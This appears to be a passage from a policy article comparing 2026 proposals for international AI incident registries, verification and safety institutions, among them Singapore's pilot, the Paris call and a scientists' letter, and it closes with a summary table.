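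Earlier summits support some of this criticism. Governments got commitments from large AI companies at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, including promises to test their systems with a new network of safety institutes. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a statement signed by 60 countries. The columnist Parmy Olson thought it did almost nothing to make AI safer. Her article *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought the summit should have turned the earlier commitments into requirements. The United States found even that statement too onerous. Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. Some of the breaches of 2026 happened at companies that had made the earlier promises.

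Those breaches show that voluntary promises did not prevent accidents, but voluntary reporting still had some use. Most of what the public knows about the breaches comes from accounts that companies volunteered, though many were late or incomplete. Martin-Bariteau's second point, about the need for people to follow up, therefore seems the stronger one for a registry. Staff do not need legal powers to ask questions and chase missing answers, but none of the five plans specifies who would employ them.

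Wong argued for starting small, because countries with different approaches to AI can cooperate sooner on a practical task than on an "elaborate new international architecture". He said a pilot would reveal the difficulties and build confidence. Because participation would be voluntary, each country could contribute as its interests and abilities allow. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models while exchanging more about risk assessment. In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron described the current efforts as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI and said he would press the Americans and Canadians to follow European rules.

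Starting small is the better choice for a registry, provided that its members can tell whether the pilot has failed. They could agree in advance to count how many reports gave the developer new information, how many described a fault also found in another country, and how long each report took to arrive. If after a year the pilot had collected only incidents already in the news, its members would have good evidence that voluntary reporting was not enough and that they needed to pass reporting laws at home. The case for starting small is weaker for verification. A country gains little from letting inspectors in while its main rivals keep them out, so a few willing governments could test the methods but would miss most of the benefit.

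### After the October meeting

The October meeting discussed managing risks together, building trust in frontier models and developing common rules. Reports of Wong's speech don't mention any country that agreed to join his pilot or a start date. Several of the same leaders met again in Paris 12 days later and adopted some of his aims, such as common incident categories, but their declaration didn't mention the pilot.

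Further UN meetings are planned for 15 December 2026 and May 2027. The September call mentions neither date and sets no deadline for deciding on an institution. Governments that wanted progress at those meetings would first need to write down what the institution would receive, who would staff it and what it could demand. The General Assembly could create a registry with an ordinary resolution, as it did for the scientific panel. But its resolutions generally do not bind member states, so a right to inspect would need a treaty or each country's consent.

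The G20 is another possible forum. Its members include both the United States and China, while neither the September call nor the Paris declaration included both. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to make AI a leading topic of the discussions and to use the AI Security Institute's expertise.

In the table, "unstated" means that the sponsors' published plans do not settle the point.

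| | Singapore's pilot | Paris call | Scientists' letter | Leaders' call | Canada's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 28 October | 9 November | 13 October | 21 September | September |
| Sponsor | Singapore | France | Researchers in AI and security | Finland and Norway | Canada |
| Supporters or members | Unstated | Nine governments on the Dutch list; companies including OpenAI and Anthropic | 499 signatories by 19 October; membership of the body unstated | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 11 more countries by 28 October | Unstated; Canada consulted the G7 |
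| Notable absentees | Unstated | US, China, Google, Meta | LeCun | US, China | Unstated |
| Who reports what | Participating countries share incidents and near misses, including those that users meet | Signatories share evaluation results, serious incidents and warning signs | Organisations report containment failures | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Unstated; some form of incident reporting |
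| Who analyses reports | Unstated | Unstated | The new body tracks failures; staff unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| What becomes public | Unstated | Non-sensitive evaluation results | Reports of containment failures, eventually | Unstated | Unstated |
| Sets standards | Common incident categories only | Common evaluation framework; national authorities set or recognise safety standards | Yes, for containment and alignment | Yes, if states create the institution | Unstated |
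| Verifies | Unstated | Independent evaluation, where appropriate | Unstated | Yes, if states create the institution | Would test models before release |
| Compels | No | No | Reporting would be compulsory; enforcement unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Status in early December | Proposed | Signed; cooperation mechanism still to be explored | Proposed | Institution still to be explored | Unconfirmed |
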